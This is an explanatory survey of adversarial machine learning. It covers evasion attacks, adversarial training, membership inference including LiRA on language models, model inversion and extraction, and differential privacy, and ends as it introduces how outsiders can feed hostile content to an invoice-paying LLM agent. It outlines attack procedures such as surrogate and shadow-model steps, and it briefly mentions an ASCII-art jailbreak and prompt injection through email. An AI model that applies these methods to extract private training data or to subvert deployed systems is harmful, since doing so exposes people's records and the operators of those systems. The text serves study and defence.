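Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues pictured them as pockets of very low probability scattered among ordinary inputs. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) recounts a comparison with the rational numbers, which lie everywhere among the real numbers although a randomly drawn real number is almost never rational. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the nearly linear behaviour that engineers had encouraged in neural networks because it makes training easier. The success of their method supports this explanation, since one crude step would seldom land in an isolated pocket. Because so many different algorithms find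 these errors, Papernot and colleagues similarly concluded in 2018 that they form continuous regions.

A third explanation is that models rely on features that do predict the label but that a slight change to the input can reverse. This is compatible with the linear account, since each of the 1,000 weak features in the example could carry a little information about the label. It is less encouraging for defenders, because a model that stops using such features probably loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

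### Attacks without the model's gradient

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient directly. An attacker who can only submit inputs has to find another way to work out which changes to an input will degrade the model's output, and the method depends on what the model returns.

If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can alter an input slightly, observe how the probabilities change, and estimate the gradient from many such trials. Xu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm against two malware detectors. It generated variants of a malicious file, kept those that the detector scored as less suspicious, and varied them again. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move along the boundary between the labels, rejecting any step that would restore the right one. NIST reports that recent black-box methods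 typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 24% of respondents allowed outsiders at least that many.

An attacker can also use a surrogate model, which takes four steps:

1. Generate some inputs and submit them to the target model.
2. Train a surrogate on these inputs, using the target's answers as labels.
3. Compute the surrogate's gradients and use them to make adversarial examples.
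4. Submit these examples to the target.

The last step works because of transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. In a 2016 preprint, Papernot and colleagues described trying this on MetaMind, an online deep learning service, without knowing the model's design or training data. They reported that MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the resulting examples, and that a simpler model trained by Amazon's service misclassified 96%. Those models are a decade old, so the percentages are not evidence about current ones. The method is still in use, and NIST also describes versions in which the attacker trains several surrogates without querying the target.

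Transfer makes sense if models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries. On the linear account, they all approach roughly the same weights, so the same small changes push each of them toward a wrong answer. The 2018 version adds that each model is wrong throughout regions that extend in many dimensions, and such regions are likely to overlap. NIST cites work by Demontis and colleagues that found two main influences on transfer, the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Getting the target to give one particular wrong answer is harder than causing just any error, but examples that fool several different surrogates at once are more likely to do it.

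Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find the smallest change that gets a malicious input accepted, where some alterations count more than others. They showed that a reasonable number is enough when features vary continuously. With discrete features, such as whether a program contains a certain piece of text, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a practical amount of time. This gives a malware detector only limited protection, because an attacker can settle for a change slightly larger than the minimum.

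### Changes that survive a camera

When the input has to pass through a sensor, tiny changes often disappear. A change of 0.01 per pixel is only two or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, and glare or a slightly different viewing angle can easily swamp it. Attackers therefore make larger changes and design them to work under many conditions:

max over r of Eₜ[ ℓ(h(t(x + r)), y) ].

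Here t is a random transformation, such as a change in distance, angle or lighting, and the attacker maximises the average loss over these transformations. Sharif and colleagues, who made the adversarial glasses, also penalised patterns that a printer could not reproduce. Eykholt and colleagues designed their road-sign stickers to work in varied physical conditions. A system that locates objects in a scene is harder to fool than one that only names them, because it examines many overlapping regions of different sizes and the attack must work in all of them.

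The 2018 version suggests that such physical limits may reduce the number of errors an attacker can cause. That seems right for subtle changes, but an attacker willing to be noticed can also put a large, conspicuous object in front of the camera.

The limits are different for program files because the altered file still has to work, so several teams whose work NIST describes built such constraints into the search. For PDF files, Laskov and a colleague found it easier to add content that PDF readers ignore but the malware detector counted.

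### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to include adversarial examples, with their correct labels, in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical by generating new ones throughout training with their fast method. Huang and colleagues wrote the idea as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ + rᵢ), yᵢ) ].

The inner part is the attack, which finds the most damaging allowed change to each training example. The outer part is training, which adjusts the parameters to minimize the loss under this attack.

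For a linear model, the inner part can be solved exactly, and the worst allowed change moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the example with 1,000 features that sum is 100, so the model must get each training input right by a margin of more than 1 to withstand a change of 0.01 per feature. Training can achieve this by spreading the scores further apart or by relying less on features that contribute little. Doubling every weight doesn't help, because it also doubles the attacker's effect.

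For deep networks nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training uses whatever an attack algorithm finds. Goodfellow and colleagues' results show the benefit, and also a sign of trouble:

| Adversarial examples made with | Errors of the ordinary network | Errors of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| The adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

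Adversarial training cut the error rate under direct attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits, although NIST reports that it usually reduces accuracy on clean data. But examples made with the *other* network fooled the trained network more often (19.6%) than examples made with its own gradients, so 17.9% cannot be the worst that a white-box attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. (It is also typical of defences that only hide a model's gradients.)

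Adversarial training protects a model only against the changes that the developer included in the inner maximum, and another algorithm may find worse changes within the same limit. Papernot and colleagues report that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a model on examples from one attack and found that it was not robust to another. Training on stronger attacks helps, but an attack that takes ten gradient steps per example increases the computation needed for training roughly elevenfold.

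Second, the attacker may step outside the limit. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of its pixel values a great deal, particularly along edges, but the photograph looks the same to a person. A model trained to withstand changes of up to 0.03 per pixel is not guaranteed to withstand this shift, or rotation, cropping or a sticker. The developer could add each of these to the allowed set, and the 2016 preprint recommends including examples from all known attacks. By 2018 Papernot and colleagues had concluded that no such method could cover every possible input.

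### Image and multimodal models in 2025

In March 2025 NIST still called adversarial examples a well-known challenge that needed more research. It named three approaches that had held up against strong attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. In randomised smoothing, the model classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. For some inputs, this gives a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain total size will alter the answer, even for classifiers trained on large sets of photographs. Formal verification proves properties of the model's output but takes a great deal of computation.

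Adversarial training and smoothing both reduce accuracy, and NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the share of hostile inputs, as in Goodfellow's 2018 calculation for image classifiers.

The evidence on models that combine images with text was mixed. Some experiments found that the second kind of input gave a model some resilience, presumably because an attacker who altered only the picture left the text intact. Others showed that attacks on both at once could succeed. NIST listed the resilience of multimodal models as an open challenge, which means that in 2025 a developer had no good grounds for assuming that a multimodal model was safer than an image classifier. Chatbots had weaknesses of the same general kind. In one attack, the user drew a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the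 chatbot gave harmful information that it withheld when the word appeared in plain text. (Prompt injection, which hides instructions in a language model's input, is a related problem.)

### Whether anyone needs small changes

Nearly all the defences that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed in 2018 assumed the same game. The attacker receives an ordinary input at random and may change it by at most ε. More than fifty papers followed these rules, many of them citing security as their motive. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would have to play by them, and found none that convinced them. They sorted attackers by what the altered input has to preserve:

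| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An appearance indistinguishable from a given original | No compelling example |
| The content of a given original | Pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A banned person disguised to get past cameras and guards |
| A payload | Spam or malware |
| Nothing | A face shown to unlock a stolen phone |

A video pirate can evade software that recognises copyrighted video by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Viewers will notice but won't mind, because they want the pirate to succeed. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs over. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value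 of a sign classifier that resists invisible changes but does worse on ordinary signs.

Later records of real evasion are consistent with this. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, played deepfakes or held up pictures of other people to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. US prosecutors say one man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system.

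Defenders of the small-change rules reply that the rules also serve purposes other than security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists measuring worst-case behaviour as a separate purpose, and notes that models which match people in average performance may still differ from them in the worst case. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) similarly argues that engineers of a self-driving car may want to know how it behaves in the worst situation even if they expect nobody to cause a crash. When safety cannot be formally proved, an adversarial example at least shows that a failure exists.

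Gilmer and colleagues had already accepted that there may be good reasons to study these rules that have nothing to do with security, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Studying the rules can also be defended on security grounds. An attacker who can make large changes to an image file can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails under small changes is also insecure against this attacker. But a model that withstands every small change may still fail when someone crops the picture, so a claim that a defence "improves security" needs evidence about the changes real attackers make.

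### The "no free lunch" theorem

All these attacks succeeded against particular models, which leaves open whether a better model would stop them. In their 2016 preprint, Papernot and colleagues try to answer this with what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. In their setup, the developer must choose a model from some class H, such as all linear models, and L is the lowest expected loss any model in H can achieve on the ordinary distribution D. An attacker replaces D with a different distribution D′. They call the attack α-effective if the lowest expected loss any model in H can achieve on D′ is L + α.

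This definition is demanding because an α-effective attack must reduce the performance of even the model in H that is best suited to D′. Causing errors in the deployed model may not be enough, since the developer could collect the adversarial examples, retrain, and perhaps do well on D′.

The theorem states that if an attack with α of at least α₀ occurs with probability q, every model in H has an expected loss of at least

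L + qα₀.

For example, if the best model has a loss of 0.05 on ordinary inputs, an attack occurs with probability 0.2, and α₀ is 0.3, then the expected loss is at least 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.11, more than twice the loss without an attacker.

The proof takes only a few lines. No model in H has a loss below 0.05 on ordinary inputs, because 0.05 is defined as the lowest. None has a loss below 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35 under attack, because that is what "effective" means. Whichever model the developer picks, its expected loss is therefore at least

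0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11.

Choosing at random among several models doesn't help, since an average of numbers that are all at least 0.35 is also at least 0.35.

The bound follows almost directly from the definition, so its significance depends on whether such attacks exist. Papernot and colleagues leave open when they do, and whether an attacker would have the resources to carry them out. In support, they offer a drawing in which a straight line separates the two labels well for most of the data, but the true boundary winds about in one corner that few ordinary inputs reach. If an attacker sends only inputs from that corner, no straight line will separate the labels well. This is plausible for simple models. But if H contains a model that is right about every input, no attack is effective and the bound is just L, which is zero.

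The preprint points out that a perfect classifier cannot be manipulated, and concludes that accuracy and robustness are not really opposed. This is consistent with the trade-off NIST calls "inherent", because that trade-off concerns the models developers can actually train, none of which is perfect.

A companion theorem says that a richer class of models can help. Suppose H′ contains H and, on any distribution, its best model has a loss lower by at least β. The preprint claims that some model in H′ then has an expected loss of no more than

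L + qα₀ − β.

With β = 0.04, the loss in the example would fall from 0.11 to 0.07. This applies only to an attack designed against the simpler class. If the attacker also finds an effective attack on H′, the first theorem applies again. A richer class also needs more data to avoid overfitting, so a developer with a fixed dataset may be unable to use it.

The proof of this second theorem seems to have a gap. It selects the model in H′ that is best under attack and assumes that this model also does well on ordinary inputs, but the definition guarantees that only for the model that is best on ordinary inputs, which may be a different one. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.01 on ordinary inputs and 0.96 under attack, and another has losses of 0.96 and 0.31. Each is better than the simpler class by 0.04 on one of the distributions, but their expected losses are 0.20 and 0.83, well above 0.07.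 A sufficiently flexible class will often contain a single model that does well on both, so the advice to use richer models may still be sound, even though the proof does not establish it.

Neither theorem appears in the 2018 version. Papernot and colleagues kept the observation that a robust model needs to be complex but this complexity makes it hard to defend, which they say "may indicate a fundamental disadvantage for the defender". They added a recommendation that future models be uncertain about inputs far from their training data, which is difficult to achieve. They had already noted in the preprint that giving a model an extra label for meaningless inputs does not stop adversarial examples, and NIST cites later work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as defending against them.

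## Leakage of training data and model parameters

The interface that lets an attacker search for adversarial examples can also reveal the model's parameters and training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records to recommend drug doses, then sells access to other hospitals. The records stay on a locked server, but training adjusted the model's parameters to fit them, so every answer the model gives depends on the records to some extent. An attacker can therefore learn about the records by querying the model, without access to the server.

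In the 2018 version of their survey, Papernot and colleagues say that machine learning makes no difference to confidentiality during training. In their view, confidentiality depends on how much access the attacker has to the computers involved, which they call "a traditional access control problem" and leave out of the survey. This is correct for an attacker who copies the database. They discuss what the finished model reveals separately, among attacks at inference. That division can mislead a defender, because the leak that appears at inference is caused by the model memorizing particular records during training.

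| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gets | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record and the model's output for it | Whether the record was in the training data | Members found at a fixed rate of false alarms |
| Model inversion, for a missing field | The model and the rest of a person's record | The missing field, such as a genetic marker | Correct guesses, compared with guessing without the model |
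| Model inversion, for a class | The model's probabilities | A typical input of that class, such as a face | How often the result identifies the right person |
| Training-data extraction | Queries, often with the start of a text | Training text, word for word | Attempts needed to obtain it |
| Property inference | The model's parameters | A fact about the whole dataset | Correct verdicts on models with known datasets |
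| Model extraction | Queries and answers | The parameters or a working copy | Error in the parameters, or agreement on new inputs |

### Membership inference with shadow models

The mere fact that a person's record was in the training data can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that your record was used also learns your diagnosis.

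Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, exploited the fact that models often behave differently on records they trained on, typically by being more confident. The attacker doesn't know the target's training data, so they build imitations, called shadow models, whose training data they do know:

1. Gather or invent records that resemble the target's training data.
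2. Train several shadow models on different samples of these records, with the same algorithm or cloud service that produced the target.
3. Query each shadow model with records it trained on and records it did not, and label the answers "in" or "out".
4. Train an attack model, one for each class, to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
5. Query the target with the record of interest and pass the answer to the attack model.

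An attacker with no data can generate records by starting from a random one and keeping the changes that make the target model more confident in a chosen class. This method worked well on simple tables of yes-or-no fields. Shokri and colleagues expected it to fail on high-resolution photographs, which have too many possible inputs to search.

"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tests an attack that identifies which records were used to train a model. The targets included models that Google's and Amazon's services had built from 10,000 shopping histories. Half of the tested records were members of the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the typical class, 94% of the records that the attack labelled as members were correct for the Google model, and 74% for the Amazon model in its default setting. The attack also found nearly all the members.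 Its accuracy against Google's model was still 90% when the shadow models used to train the attack were built only from invented records. In a test on Texas hospital stays, more than 70% of the records labelled as members were correct for half of the classes.

Some of these models were badly overfitted. One image classifier labeled only 20% of new images correctly, and a model that generalizes so poorly behaves very differently on its training records than on new ones. *ML-Leaks* (2018) soon made the attack easier by replacing the many shadow models with one and dropping the requirement to know the target's structure.

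### True positives at a low false-positive rate

The 94% figure depends on half of the candidates being members. With that split, if the attack finds nearly all members and 94% of the people it flags are members, it must also flag about 6% of non-members. In a population of 10,000 where one person in 100 is a member, the same attack would flag about 100 members and 630 non-members, so about six in seven of its flags would be wrong.

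In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that average accuracy is the wrong measure of an attack even when there are equal numbers of members and non-members. They compared two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about each user. The first completely exposes some people, but the second is practically useless. They recommended fixing a very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly identified as members, and reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members correctly identified.

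The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Against a model for classifying small photographs, it was right about 60% of the time. But only 48% of the photographs with the lowest 1% of losses were in the training data, even though the attack should be most reliable there. Some photographs are easy, and the model does well on them whether or not it trained on them. None of the photographs with the highest 1% of losses were in the training data.

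Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, corrects for this by asking how models usually treat the particular record. The attacker trains shadow models so that half include the record and half do not. Each model gives some probability p to the correct label, which the attacker converts to

φ(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ),

because these values roughly follow a normal distribution. They fit one normal curve to the "in" models and one to the "out" models, and compute

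Λ = (height of the "in" curve at the target's value) / (height of the "out" curve there).

Suppose the "in" models average 4 on an unusual record and the "out" models average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target gives 3.5, Λ is e³, or about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. On an easy record, the averages might be 6 and 5.8. A target value of 6 then gives a Λ of only 1.02. The loss attack would wrongly rank the easy record as the more likely member, because the target is more confident about it.

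The next table gives results for the photograph classifier. It includes an attack by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Long and colleagues' attack has the worst average result but the second-best result at the low false-positive rate that matters most. The classifier labelled 92% of new photographs correctly, so a model can leak without being badly overfitted. LiRA used 256 shadow models here, which was feasible because each took about six minutes to train. An attacker who wants to prepare before knowing which records to test can train only "out" models, which are trained without those records, and will find at most a fifth fewer members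 at this false-positive rate.

LiRA remains a standard reference. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) calls it the state of the art when the attacker has enough shadow models. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports an attack that improves the true-positive rate by more than 25% over strong competing attacks at low false-positive rates.

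### Membership inference on language models

Training 256 copies of a large language model is impractical, so researchers tried attacks that needed less computation and used only the model's own output. Several reported good results, but their non-members, the texts assumed to be absent from the training data, were published after the model's training cut-off. Newer text differs in topics and wording, so an attack could succeed by detecting its age. In controlled tests, such attacks often did barely better than guessing. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports that most attacks that do not correct for each text's difficulty recognise non-members much better than members, which is a familiar fault.

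It was unclear whether membership inference attacks were too weak or language models revealed little about their training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models on web text and attacking them with LiRA. They used 128 shadow models in each main experiment and trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, in a single pass over the data. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack scores a random member (a text in the training data) higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

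| Parameters in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA, a membership inference attack, beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues were surprised to find no steady trend as the model and dataset grew together. When they trained every size on the same 8.3 million documents, larger models did leak more. A developer who enlarges both the model and the dataset should therefore not expect to predict the risk from model size alone.

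Repeating the training data mattered more. The attack's AUC against a 44-million-parameter model was 0.620 after one pass over the data, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. However, at the lowest false-positive rates, the attack sometimes found fewer members after later passes, so the rise in AUC overstates the gain for an attacker who needs to be sure.

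Long documents and documents seen late in training were easier to identify as training data. The published version of *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* adds that many verdicts on whether a single text was in the training data were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, because they changed with the randomness of training. A test of whether a company trained on someone's essay could therefore return "yes" for one model and "no" for another trained on identical data.

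Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what attacks that need less compute could achieve in the same setting. That seems reasonable as long as nothing beats LiRA, which is no longer safe to assume. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes CAMIA, an attack that researchers at the browser company and the National University of Singapore designed specifically for language models. They say it nearly doubles the detection accuracy of earlier approaches. The largest model Hayes and colleagues tested had about a billion parameters, so their results are at best indirect evidence about today's commercial models.

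### Extracting memorised text

In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to produce a training record. With a language model, they can supply the start of a document and see whether the model continues it word for word. Because models choose words partly at random, a single failure proves little. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

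1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Hayes and colleagues used this measure to test whether texts that LiRA identifies as training data are also easy to extract. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA most strongly judged to be in the training data of the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were. They then calculated the probability, q, that the model would continue the first 50 tokens of each document with the correct next 50. Even for the training document that was easiest to extract, q was about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

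So a model can reveal that it was trained on a text even when it is unlikely to reproduce that text. Much earlier work instead treated the two risks as closely linked. Language models can still reproduce training text in other cases. The experiment covered one small model that was trained on each document once, and Hayes and colleagues cite earlier studies that successfully extracted training data.

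Carlini and colleagues explain that extraction attacks also build on membership inference, which an attacker can use to separate real training text from text the model has newly generated. An attacker who misses a training document loses that one document, while a false positive leads them to believe an invented record is real.

### Does model inversion reveal a record?

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied models that set doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug whose right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. They showed that an attacker with the model and some demographic facts about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. Papernot and colleagues add that the attacker also knew the patient's stable dose. The attacker tries each possible marker and picks the one that best fits what they know. Fredrikson and colleagues called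 this model inversion because it runs the model backwards from output to input.

Critics disputed whether this was a leak from the training data. Papernot and colleagues, citing Frank McSherry, find it unclear whether the genetic information came from the model or from the strong correlation between dose and genes. Shokri and colleagues go further, arguing that such a correlation, once discovered, applies to the whole population, including people whose records were not in the training data. The developer can prevent the inference only by making the model useless.

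The objection seems right about the cause. A stranger has still learned something about the patient's genes, but withdrawing the patient's record from the training data would not have prevented it. A researcher can separate leakage from correlation by running the attack on patients inside and outside the training data. If it guesses the marker correctly for 60% of both groups, it has found only a correlation. If it succeeds for 75% of patients in the training data and 60% of those outside it, and the groups are otherwise alike, the 15-point gap comes from the records. *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) calls this form of the attack "attribute inference" and defines it for people whose data trained the model, which makes the comparison with outsiders especially important.

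A later form of model inversion, also by Fredrikson and others, starts from a class and searches for an input that the model assigns to it with high confidence. The result is an average of what the model associates with the class, not a particular training record. This reveals nobody's data for a class such as "dog", but in a face recognition model each class is one person, so the average may be a recognisable portrait. Papernot and colleagues find the demonstration convincing for this reason.

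*The Secret Revealer* improved the portraits by first learning from public images what faces generally look like, then searching only among plausible faces. Its attack identified people about 75% more accurately than earlier work. Realistic details in a portrait may come from the public images rather than the private data, which makes it harder to tell what has leaked. The paper also proves that a model's vulnerability to inversion rises with its predictive power, because both depend on a strong correlation between features and labels.

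### Properties of the whole dataset

A model can leak facts about its training data as a whole that no single record contains. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on logs from computers running bitcoin software. The classifier could reveal whether the owner had patched the machines against two well-known hardware flaws, which would be more useful to an intruder than any one line of the logs.

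Papernot and colleagues describe a method by Ateniese and colleagues for inferring whether a model's training data has a particular property. The attacker makes several datasets, some with the property and some without, and trains a model on each. They then train a second classifier, which takes these models as input and predicts whether their training data had the property, and apply it to the target model. The attacker needs white-box access to the target and has to train the models with the same technique the target's owner used.

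### Copying the model

An attacker can sometimes recover a model's parameters by ordinary algebra. Take a model with two features that computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and converts it to a probability p. The function φ from LiRA reverses the conversion, so every answer gives an equation:

φ(p) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | φ(p) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
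| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ = −1 |

Three queries recover all three parameters. A model of this kind with 1,000 features takes 1,001 queries. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach, called equation solving, against real prediction services. Papernot and colleagues note that it is hard to scale when the service returns only a label, since a label shows which side of the boundary an input is on but does not provide an equation.

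The attacker can then train a new model on the target's answers, as they would to build a surrogate for evasion, but with the copy itself as the goal. Papernot and colleagues report that an attacker who knows the general type of model can reconstruct it with about as many queries as the owner had training examples. This takes little effort for a model trained on 10,000 records, but for one trained on millions it may take more effort than collecting the data. The copy's parameters can be quite different from the original's, so the attacker judges the copy by how often it agrees with the original on new inputs.

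### Differential privacy

Shokri and colleagues considered simple precautions against membership inference, such as rounding the model's output probabilities or returning only the most likely classes. Differential privacy comes with a mathematical proof, and Carlini and colleagues warn that many defences without one have failed against better attacks.

For example, a survey might ask people whether they use an illegal drug. Each person tells the truth with probability one-half and otherwise says "yes" or "no" at random, so a user says "yes" three-quarters of the time and a non-user one-quarter. One "yes" is weak evidence about the person, but with thousands of answers the surveyor can still estimate how many respondents use the drug. The developers of one web browser collected usage statistics with a version of this method.

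For machine learning, let A be a randomised training algorithm, and let T and T′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(T′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. In the survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

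The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Suppose T contains your record and T′ does not, and let S be the set of trained models that would lead the attacker to say "member". If your record is in the data, the attacker says "member" with probability Pr[A(T) ∈ S], which is the true-positive rate. If it isn't, the probability is Pr[A(T′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

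This holds for any attack, including one by somebody who has the parameters and knows every other record in the dataset. With δ small enough to ignore, the limits are:

| ε | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at a false-positive rate of 1%, the differential privacy bound on membership inference allows a true-positive rate of up to 2,981%. This has no effect, since no rate can exceed 100%. The bound limits the attacker only at much lower false-positive rates. At 0.001%, for example, they can identify at most about 3% of members.

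These are upper bounds, and a model trained with ε = 8 may leak far less in practice. An attack gives a lower bound on leakage. LiRA identified 8.4% of members in the photograph classifier at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the ratio of true to false positive rates was 84. Since ln 84 is about 4.4, the developer could not truthfully have claimed an ε below 4.4 for that training procedure, again ignoring δ.

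The differential privacy guarantee covers a single record, but a patient may have several. If three of the hospital's records belong to the same patient, the factor e^ε becomes e^(3ε). With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the maximum true positive rate of a membership inference attack rises from 2.7% to about 20%.

### Training with clipped, noisy gradients

A developer can get this guarantee by changing how each record affects the parameters. Papernot and colleagues credit a method by Abadi and colleagues with stronger guarantees than earlier ones for neural networks. In ordinary training, the algorithm takes a batch of records, computes a gradient for each, and moves the parameters along the average. The private version changes this in two places:

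update direction = (1/m) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ].

Here m is the batch size and gᵢ is the gradient for record i. The factor min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, which is called clipping. The noise has a standard deviation proportional to C.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1, and one odd record in a batch of 100 has a gradient of length 20. Clipping reduces that length to 1. If the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 1, nobody can reliably tell from this update whether the odd record was present. If the other 99 records each move a parameter by 0.5 in the same direction, their total of about 50 stands out from the noise. The model therefore still learns common patterns but has trouble learning anything from a single record. Privacy loss accumulates with each update, so longer training requires more noise or a larger ε.

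The same mechanism explains the loss of accuracy. A disease with five patients in the dataset looks much like five odd records, so the model may never learn it. Carlini and colleagues cite work suggesting that the best possible accuracy may require some memorisation. Papernot and colleagues wrote in 2018 that developers of neural networks could put only loose limits on how much one record affects the result, so they had to add a lot of randomness, which often made the models less useful. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues found that differential privacy could prevent model inversion, but only with a risk of harm to patients that they considered too high. This is unsurprising if the attack relied on the link between dose and genes, since the dosing model needs that link too.

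Developers who also have public, unlabelled data can sometimes do better. As in the voting defence against poisoning, they split the private data and train a model on each part. These "teacher" models vote on labels for the public data, and the developers add noise to the vote counts. They then train a "student" model on the labelled public data and release only the student.

Differential privacy does not stop model extraction. Clipping and noise act during training, and the parameters are fixed afterwards. In the two-feature example, noise might have produced a w₁ of 1.8 instead of 2, and the same three queries would recover 1.8. The copy reveals no more about any patient than differential privacy allowed the original to reveal, but the hospital's competitor now has the dosing model. Property inference can still work too, because a fact about the whole dataset does not depend on any one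 record. A company that wants to keep its model confidential has to restrict the queries or the detail of the answers, but a customer who sends enough queries can still train a copy on the labels alone.

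## Large language models and the software supply chain

A company that builds on a large language model controls much less of its pipeline than a hospital that trains a dosing model on its own records. Vassilev and colleagues note that with generative systems, which produce text or images, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application.

Suppose a small company wants an assistant to handle suppliers' bills. The company downloads a language model from a public repository and connects it to the company's mailbox, document store and bank account. An employee asks the assistant to pay the December bills, and it finds the invoices and sends the money.

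### From web crawl to payment

The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly gathered from the web, then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of good answers written by people. Often, people also compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

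The company then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for its application. When an employee makes a request, the company's software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can also output a request to use a tool, such as a mail search or a bank transfer. A program runs the tool, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. A system that works in this loop is called an agent.

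| Stage | What it supplies | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Text for pretraining | Anyone who publishes a web page or buys an expired domain |
| Pretraining | The base model's parameters | The developer's engineers and the authors of the code they use |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Sample answers and comparisons | Hired workers, volunteers, sometimes users |
| Model repository | The model file | Anyone can upload a new model; replacing an existing one takes the publisher's account |
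| System prompt | Standing instructions | The company's developers |
| Request | The task | The employee |
| Retrieved documents | Facts for the task | Suppliers, and anyone who can send the company an email |
| Tools | Search results, account balances | Whoever runs the tool or supplies its data |
| Action | A payment or a message | The program that carries out the model's output |

Outsiders can add content to the web crawl, the repository and the retrieved documents. An attacker who poisons the crawl may need only a few hundred documents, but has to wait for a developer to train on them and hope that the effect survives fine-tuning. A malicious email, by contrast, reaches the model the next time the assistant reads the mailbox.

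### Instructions and data in one input

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens. If s is the system prompt, u the employee's request and d the retrieved document, the model computes

P(next token | s, u, d)

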